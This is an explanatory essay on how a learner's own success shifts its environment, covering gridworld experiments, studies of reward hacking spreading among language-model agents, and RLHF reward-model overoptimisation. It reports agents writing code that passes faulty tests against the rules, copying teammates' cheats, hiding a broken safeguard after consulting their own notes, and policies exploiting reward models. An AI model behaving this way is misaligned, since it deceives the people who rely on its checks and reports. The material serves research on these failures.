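Great tits have almost no influence on how fast the timing of spring changes. If the climate changes at a steady rate, the gap between when the birds breed and the best time to breed settles at a fixed size, and if the climate stops changing, the gap closes. Neither has to happen when a population changes its own environment, because as the population gets better at changing it, the environment can change faster.

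Suppose a population has the same correction time as the birds, 21 generations, and its target moves by 0.1 units per generation. If that speed stays constant, the population trails the target by 2.1 units for as long as the change lasts. Now suppose the population causes the change, and what it learns lets it double the speed every ten generations. After 50 generations the target is moving by 3.2 units per generation and the population trails by about 27. From then on the gap also doubles every ten generations. Selection works as well as before and covers more distance each generation, but the gap still grows without limit.

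Human history resembles the second case because knowledge accumulates much faster than genes change. Industrial chemists could introduce new foods within a few years. Gradient descent is far quicker than natural selection, so the comparison carries over to AI in how fast the environment changes relative to how fast the learner adapts, not in the number of generations.

Greater ability doesn't always make the environment change faster, since people also use it to keep their surroundings steady, as Laland and Brown stress. A population whose drives led it into serious trouble might also lose the ability to keep changing its environment. Change accelerates only if the population's abilities grow and its drives lead it to use them to make new things rather than to preserve old conditions.

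### Culture as a faster corrector

People can also correct their behaviour without waiting for a gene to spread. They notice what harms them, change their habits and teach their children. IQ scores allow a comparison between the speeds of genetic and environmental change. When Kong and colleagues extend their result to all the genes that affect education, they get an expected fall of about 0.3 IQ points per decade. Measured IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, which many researchers attribute to changes in society and technology. If Iceland saw a similar rise, its environment was changing test scores about ten times faster than its genes were, and in the opposite direction.

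Theory also suggests that culture should take over when the world changes quickly. *Evolution in a Changing Environment* (2013) models a choice between genes that suit one particular environment and a neutral strategy tied to none. Above a critical speed of change, the specialised genes stop being worthwhile. Milk drinking lasted long enough for genes to adapt to it, but languages seem to change too fast for that, so people learn them.

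Culture can also correct human drives, which is a serious objection to treating natural selection as the only thing that could have kept them aligned with reproduction. But culture mostly corrects problems that bother people. Towns built drains because people didn't want to die of typhoid. Few people mind having two great-grandchildren instead of six, so culture is less likely to correct drives that lead to fewer descendants.

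Culture can also widen the gap. Collins and Page describe a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit their preferences about family size from their parents but copy their way of life from anyone they admire. In a society where everyone has a large family, people who would prefer a small one have nobody to copy. Once a few examples appear, small families spread quickly and births fall. Those who still want many children then make up a growing share of each generation, and births recover over many generations. Another attractive way of life with few children could spread before the recovery is complete.

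## Experiments in which an agent's own success changes its situation

Shah and colleagues studied agent-induced shifts using two simple grid games. As the agent gets better, it removes monsters from one game and trees from the other, which changes what it ought to do next. The reward was correct in both games, so the bad behaviour came from what the agents had learned to pursue.

### Monster Gridworld

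The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn nothing by themselves. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters, then on apples once the monsters are gone.

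Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length they trained ten agents with different random seeds, each for at least three billion steps. They discarded the best and worst of the ten and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

There are almost always monsters during the first 25 steps, so an agent that pursues shields for their own sake does about as well as one that pursues them only for protection. After that, the trained agents had often destroyed every monster. Those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, although there was nothing left to protect against, and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, and their behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around.

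The short episodes contained the information the agents needed, because the agents earned points for the apples they ate and never for shields. But preferring shields lost them very few points while monsters were about, so training only weakly discouraged the preference.

Longer training episodes fixed the problem because they gave the agent time to destroy the monsters and continue after they were gone. The agent then collected fewer apples whenever it detoured to a shield, so training could correct the habit. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

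*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls this kind of change a "proxy-distinguishing" shift, meaning that the goal and the proxy recommend the same behaviour in most training levels but different behaviour in most levels the agent meets later. The definition is about whole levels, but the idea also applies to steps within an episode. If the last monster disappears at step 40, a 25-step episode has no monster-free steps, while a 100-step episode has 60 and a 200-step episode has 160.

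Whether the agent induced this shift depends on what the test is compared with. Compared with the end of training, only the running time changed, since the agent's policy was the same. But an agent not skilled enough to pick up shields would still have been dodging monsters at step 200, so the shift required both skill and extra time. A developer could cause a similar shift by running a competent system for longer than it ever ran in training.

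### Tree Gridworld

In the other game, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid, which starts with ten trees. Whenever there are fewer than ten, a new one may appear. If n trees are standing, the chance of this at each step is

$$r(n) = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

This comes to 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

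The game never resets, and there is no separate test. The agent learns while it acts, in a world that still bears the marks of everything it has done. Shah and colleagues count all its experience so far as training, and whatever it meets next as new. They ran 256 copies of the world in parallel, all with the same policy, and divided what happened into four phases:

| Phase | What the agent does | What happens to the trees |
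|---|---|---|
| A | Moves at random and rarely chops | There are usually ten |
| B | Chops well, even when only one to three trees are left | Most copies of the world lose all their trees |
| C | Stops seeking out trees when only one to three are left | Trees and reward recover |
| D | Seeks out trees only when there are at least seven | There are usually six to nine |

Until just before phase B, chopping faster had always earned the agent more, so its experience fitted both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Then the agent became good enough to clear the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. In an empty world, a new tree takes a million steps to appear, on average. Across 256 empty worlds, one would appear about every 3,900 steps, so the agent had very little to learn from.

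The published graphs show a single run, chosen at random, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and this time could never recover.

Here the agent clearly induced the shift. If it had kept its phase A policy, there would usually have been ten trees throughout.

### A small harvest model

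A simple model shows why the agent's skill alone can turn a harmless proxy into a ruinous one. Suppose a wood can hold ten trees. If x trees are standing, 0.4x(1 − x/10) grow back at each step, and the agent chops h:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.4\,x_t\left(1-\frac{x_t}{10}\right) - h$$

Regrowth is slow when the wood is nearly empty, because few trees can seed new ones, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room. It peaks at exactly one tree per step, when the wood has five trees.

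Suppose the agent's proxy is "chop as fast as you can". If it can chop only 0.5 trees per step, the wood shrinks from ten trees to about 8.5 and stays there. If it can chop 1.5, it always chops more than can grow back, and the last tree falls at step 14. The proxy and the rules of the wood are the same in both cases, and only the agent's maximum chopping speed differs.

Until its speed reaches one tree per step, the agent gains from every improvement. At 0.9 trees per step, it would earn 0.9 points per step indefinitely, with 6.6 trees standing. Its experience therefore supports the proxy up to the speed at which the proxy fails. Even above that speed, the early rewards don't reveal the problem. The fast agent earns 1.5 points at each of its first 13 steps, and the slow agent's total doesn't overtake the fast agent's until step 41. A trainer who compared them after 20 steps would pick the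 agent that had destroyed the wood.

The model leaves out one source of warning. In the gridworld, the last few trees tend to be far away, so an agent would probably earn less as trees became scarce.

### Whether these are failures of competence

One could object that a more capable agent would have noticed that the monsters were gone or foreseen what would happen to the trees, and that the tree agent did eventually learn.

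This objection is weak for Monster Gridworld. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The agents trained on short episodes could already find their way to apples and collected some. They mainly lacked a reason to stop collecting shields.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent failed partly through lack of foresight. By phase B it could chop trees competently, but to chop sustainably it also had to learn, in some form, that new trees depend on old ones. It took a long time to learn this, although for much of that time there was hardly anything to chop. The agent recovered only because the experimenters had given trees a one-in-a-million chance of returning to an empty grid.

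Language models can be used to test whether foresight helps, because their training data covers overfishing and they don't have to discover it by trial and error. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had groups of models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. No model preserved the resource in every run of all three. But *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025) shows that greater ability can also protect a resource. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 started with catches of less than half the stock and kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. Weaker models typically took more than 70% at once, and the fishery collapsed within two months.

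Newer models still fail in some conditions. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that refilled along the same kind of curve as the wood. Each copy had to keep its own electricity supply going and was told that heavy use could reduce future capacity, but the copies couldn't talk to one another. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round beyond what they could supply themselves. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) essentially preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they overdrew it, and by rounds 5 to 7 of 24 it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

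The models could have avoided depleting the reserve, since even an agent that cared only about its own supply would have preserved it if it discounted the future by no more than about 5% per round. The experimenters moved the system past the threshold by slowing the refilling, so the models' own skill didn't cause the shift. But the results show that an agent can read a warning about depletion and still deplete the resource. Two of the three models were small and cheap, and stronger ones might do better.

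The gridworlds show that an agent given a correct reward and ordinary training can create a situation in which it competently pursues the wrong thing. They provide little evidence about how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show the failure. Monster Gridworld took a good deal of adjusting. At first the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In both games, the experimenters also knew in advance which proxy to look for, whereas a developer usually won't know.

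### Cheating that spreads between language-model agents

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its context (the text it reads before producing its next output) keeps changing. An agent that writes code, notes or messages will often read them later, and so will other agents. The agent's work can therefore create situations that its developers never tested.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that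 returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record but not the sentence.

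Accepted cheats spread quickly once they were in the record. Of the agents who saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that difference could arise because certain problems tempt every agent that works on them, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record to allow a fairer comparison. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

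Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents seem to infer from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed, and even a rejected cheat can show them how to do it, because its code passes the test.

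Cheating can carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the effect here depended mainly on the conversation.

To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted agent's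 cheating doesn't always spread.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the shift came from outside the agents that read it. The live teams, however, wrote their own records. Since every member ran the same model, that model's policy produced the text that then made its copies cheat. The failure is reward hacking, not goal misgeneralisation, because the cheats passed the check that the agents faced. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

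### When copying dies out and when it grows

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tasks, then gave their code to other models as reference. After seeing ten programs from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. Cheats that looked like ordinary testing code generally spread more than cheats that looked out of place. Most of the open models rarely copied either kind, perhaps because some couldn't work out how.

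Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each agent learns from the previous one's passing code. A simple calculation suggests when a rare cheat will become more common. Suppose a share x of the passing programs are cheats and each agent reads k of them. If x is small, the chance of seeing a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent who sees one copies it, and u the chance that an agent who sees none passes honestly. The share of cheats in the next round is then roughly

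$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x$$

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating nearly halves each round if agents can solve 90% of the tasks honestly, but grows by two-thirds if they can solve only 30%. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across all tasks, but on tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several models after the original cheater had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the justifications written into the code became more frequent and more persuasive. Fewer cheats got through when agents reviewed code before delivery, though separate reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

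### Agents that mislead themselves

An agent's notes on its own correct work can also lead it to act wrongly later. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair out-of-date software tests. The code was right, so changing the tests was the correct repair, and the agents took notes on how they had done it. The researchers then gave them the opposite problem, in which a safeguard was broken and the test that caught it was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 3% of cases without any memory, in 82% with its notes, and in less than 1% with a full transcript of the same repairs. The harm therefore came from what the agent chose to write down, which was often a general rule about updating tests that disagree with the code.

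This resembles Monster Gridworld, since an agent keeps using a procedure that worked in one situation in another where it does harm. But here the researchers chose both situations, and the agent supplied only the notes. More capable models weren't reliably safer. On programming tasks with faulty tests like Vaid's, notes from ten legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

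Past actions can also outweigh a new instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models trade shares to maximise profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in their instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering.

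### How far the danger extends

Ideas that agents have to persuade one another to adopt seem to spread less easily than working code. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread better than harmful ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

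Vaid's results suggest that warnings work best early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that was marked as accepted. By then, the agents had evidence around them that cheating worked.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that AI companies' safety tests could miss this kind of change, because a model that behaves well before release may acquire dangerous aims from what it later reads. It cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research thinks today's models are quite unlikely to become consistently hostile this way, because they are poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expects the risk to grow as they improve. Vaid recommends that developers test models in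 groups, where agents can see one another's graded work.

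## Learned rewards that fail under the policy they train

Developers can't write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better one in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As training changes the language model, its answers stop resembling the ones people judged, and the scores become less reliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model kept apologising until the run collapsed.

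Here the proxy is the training signal, whereas in CoinRun the learner came to pursue a proxy on its own. A chatbot that apologises for everything because its reward model favours apologies is therefore reward hacking. But the reward model is also a learner, and its training did not establish whether apologies make answers good or are merely common in good answers.

The shift is agent-induced. If the language model's policy had not changed, the reward model would have kept scoring the kind of answer it was trained on. Researchers can also measure this shift and its effects far more precisely than they can measure similar shifts in human history.

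### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model to avoid the cost of collecting huge numbers of human judgements. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

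To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the KL divergence between the new policy π and the original π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is zero if the policies are the same and grows as the new policy favours answers y that the old one rarely gave. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward closely followed two formulas:

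$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and how it was trained.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the true reward to 0.66, although the small reward model gives these answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

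Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the scores can't easily explain the fall, because if each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the true reward, though by less than it raised the scores.

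Larger reward models and more data improved the results, but a larger policy did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable policy always exploits its reward sooner, but the team tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want.

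*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that reward scores for counselling and creative writing rose steadily while quality on separate benchmarks began to fall. Penalties that changed during training let quality keep improving for much longer.

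More human judgements allow developers to optimise further, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In their model, nobody has any grounds for expecting an answer outside that set to be better than average, so the gain can't exceed that of the best answer in the set. If answers vary in quality along a bell curve, the best of a larger set is only slightly better. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise √ln M by about 40%.

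Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula fitted the peak rewards well. But in their main experiment, a formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. Either way, the safe amount of optimisation grows slowly with the amount of data. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

### Why a low error is no guarantee

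In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues argue against relying on tests with held-out judgements to avoid these failures, because a reward model's low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

Suppose a language model gives honest answers, each worth 1, 99.9% of the time and persuasive fabrications, each worth 0, the other 0.1%. The reward model scores every honest answer correctly but gives every fabrication a 2. Its average error on the language model's answers is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Yet a policy that maximises the reward model's score always fabricates and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

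A small enough average error would guarantee that fabrications score below honest answers. For that, the reward model's error on fabrications has to be less than 1. If fabrications are one answer in a thousand, an average error below 0.001 is enough to guarantee this, but if they are one in a million, the average error has to be below one in a million. Language models can produce an enormous number of different answers, nearly all of them very rare, so no error rate that developers could realistically measure would be low enough.

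The damage also depends on how hard the developers optimise. If they use the same reward model to choose the best of 10 answers, they get a fabrication about 1% of the time, because such a small sample rarely contains one. The rate rises to 63% when they choose the best of 1,000.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited judgements of the original policy's answers may not lead to the best policy if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. For example, if quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but every judged answer has fewer than 200 words, a straight line fitted to the judgements will slope upwards however many there are. A policy trained on it will write too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward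 model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will lead to, which accuracy on held-out comparisons can't establish.

### Limiting the states a policy visits

Developers usually respond by penalising the policy for moving away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking, then ask what such a penalty should measure.

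One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes rewards unrelated to the designers' aim. A policy optimised for the proxy is hacking it if it earns less true reward than the base policy did, so a mediocre policy that still improves on the base policy doesn't count.

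One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but stopped the cars behind them from ever joining it.

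Standard RLHF penalises changes in how the policy chooses actions in each state it reaches. Small changes of this kind can still take the policy somewhere quite new. Suppose an agent walks along a long corridor, and the base policy steps left or right with equal probability. A new policy steps right 55% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.005 per step. After 10,000 steps, it will be around 1,000 paces to the right of the start, whereas the base policy would rarely be more than 200 paces away in either direction.

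Laidlaw and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar to it action by action, but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also report a proof that almost none of the penalties based only on action choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

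They propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, a version of the state distribution that also counts actions and usually gives later steps less weight. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the occupancy has changed. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

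Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence. A policy that always gives an answer the base policy gave one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. If the base policy gave the answer one time in a million, the KL divergence doubles and the chi-squared divergence rises a thousandfold.

The true rewards in four simulations were as follows, with higher numbers better:

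| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action choices (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic controls | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

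The occupancy penalty did better in all four. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for insulin, but only about 11% for pandemic controls. These results use the best strength for each penalty, chosen by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The bound also holds only if the new policy stays within the places the base policy went, so it doesn't cover an agent whose new abilities take it somewhere new.

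For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In this setting, Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, a difference well within the variation between runs. The distinction between the two kinds matters for agents that take many steps, because each action affects what they face next.

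### Refitting the reward model

Developers can let the policy move, instead of holding it back, and then ask people to judge its new answers. In iterated RLHF, they fit a new reward model to these judgements, train the policy again and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated that if α and β stayed the same in every round, splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the true reward. The highest achievable reward would be k times that of a single round, because each round would repeat the gain of the first. They warned that this could hold only up to some number of rounds.

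Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, policies that had moved far from the original had negative true rewards, while after four rounds of refitting, policies that had moved equally far had positive ones. But for most methods the gains from refitting shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method. In every round, the proxy and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the answers judged most recently.

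The best method pooled the judgements from all rounds, fitted the reward model to them and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Training the reward model on pooled judgements takes more compute with every round, but using only the latest judgements, or a sample from all rounds, worked less well. Continuing from the latest policy was much worse, as the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model was refitted each round. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Gao and colleagues assumed in their calculation that each round can build on the last, but in these experiments over-optimisation often persisted from one round to the next.

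Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model using only existing human judgements, giving more weight to those about answers that the current policy is likely to write. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to reference summaries rose from 63% to 74%. The reweighting may account for only part of this gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original, and in a single-run comparison that change alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement. To limit noise, the team also flattened the weights so heavily that a weight of 1,000 would become about 1.007.

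Refitting the reward model can make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy produces the data for its own next reward model, and that ordinary training ignores this influence. They describe a loop in which the policy exploits a fault in the reward model and refitting on the resulting answers reinforces that fault. In their small experiments, this loop was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

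Gauthier and colleagues' remedy makes the policy account for how its answers will change the reward model. If people mark down an overrated answer, the next reward model will score it lower, so the policy has less incentive to give it. In tests that included a one-billion-parameter language model, this prevented the collapse. However, it also gives the policy an incentive to influence the reward model that will later score it, which is the kind of incentive that Krueger and colleagues' tests were designed to detect. The remedy's formula gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. Its safety therefore depends on people's judgements, because answers that fool them could earn that bonus.

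Training the reward model alongside the policy has a similar limit. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), one model set problems for another, and a reward model marked the solutions. With the reward model fixed, the problems eventually became too hard for it to mark confidently, and the problem-setter exploited this because its reward rose with uncertainty. Training the reward model on the new problems prolonged progress. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its judge can settle into a less visible form of reward hacking, and reports that systems relying only on self-generated rewards often fail without fresh human judgements.

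## Why training on the deployment distribution leaves gaps

The CoinRun agent mostly stopped running past the coin once its training included enough levels with the coin somewhere else. An obvious remedy for failing proxies is therefore to train a system on the situations it will meet in use. Coverage is the extent to which training includes those situations, and with full coverage there would be no new situation for a proxy to fail in. The case against relying on this remedy has four premises:

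1. The situations a system meets in use depend on the policy it follows there.
2. Training changes that policy.
3. A more capable policy reaches some situations that trainers can't produce, can't simulate or can't judge.
4. In some of those situations, what the system pursues may no longer serve the criterion.

If all four are true, trainers can't cover deployment completely and may miss the situations where a proxy fails. The first two are hard to dispute, but they limit coverage less than they seem to, because trainers can let the learner produce the situations it trains on.

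### Training on the learner's own mistakes

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's choices from demonstrations, which include only situations the expert gets into. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so a learner that copies one has few examples of how to steer back. A small mistake can therefore put the learner in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

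Suppose a learner makes a mistake in a fraction e of the expert's situations, and a drive lasts T steps. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, and when e is small the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,eT^2$$

With one mistake per 10,000 steps and a drive of 1,000 steps, this comes to about 50. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that the extra cost is at most eT², and note that it can grow this fast.

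Their remedy is a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert demonstrates the task and the trainers fit a first policy. That policy then drives, while the expert records the right action for each situation it gets into. The trainers add these records to the data, fit a new policy to everything collected so far, and repeat. If the final policy makes mistakes in a fraction e of the situations that it gets into itself, the extra cost is at most

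$$u\,e\,T$$

where u is the most that a single mistake would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of three steps, the same error rate costs 0.3 steps per drive instead of 50.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Learners that trained only on a human's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen. In a version of Super Mario Bros., policies trained only to copy the expert got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck because earlier policies had got stuck during training.

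Reinforcement learning has the same advantage, because the agent trains on situations that its own policy leads to. So the first two premises alone don't make the remedy fail. But the games also made the remedy easy to apply. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. The human could judge how to steer from any position, and the expert for Mario was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and work out exactly what each action would do.

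Those conditions matter because u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If an office assistant program emails a client's confidential files to a competitor, no expert can get them back. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for simple copying.

### When the world responds to the policy

The kart's driving didn't change the racetrack. By contrast, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, it changes the interest it charges, which changes the results again.

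Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would default anyway, and each percentage point of default that the bank predicts adds another ε points. If the bank predicts whatever happened last year, its predictions follow

$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

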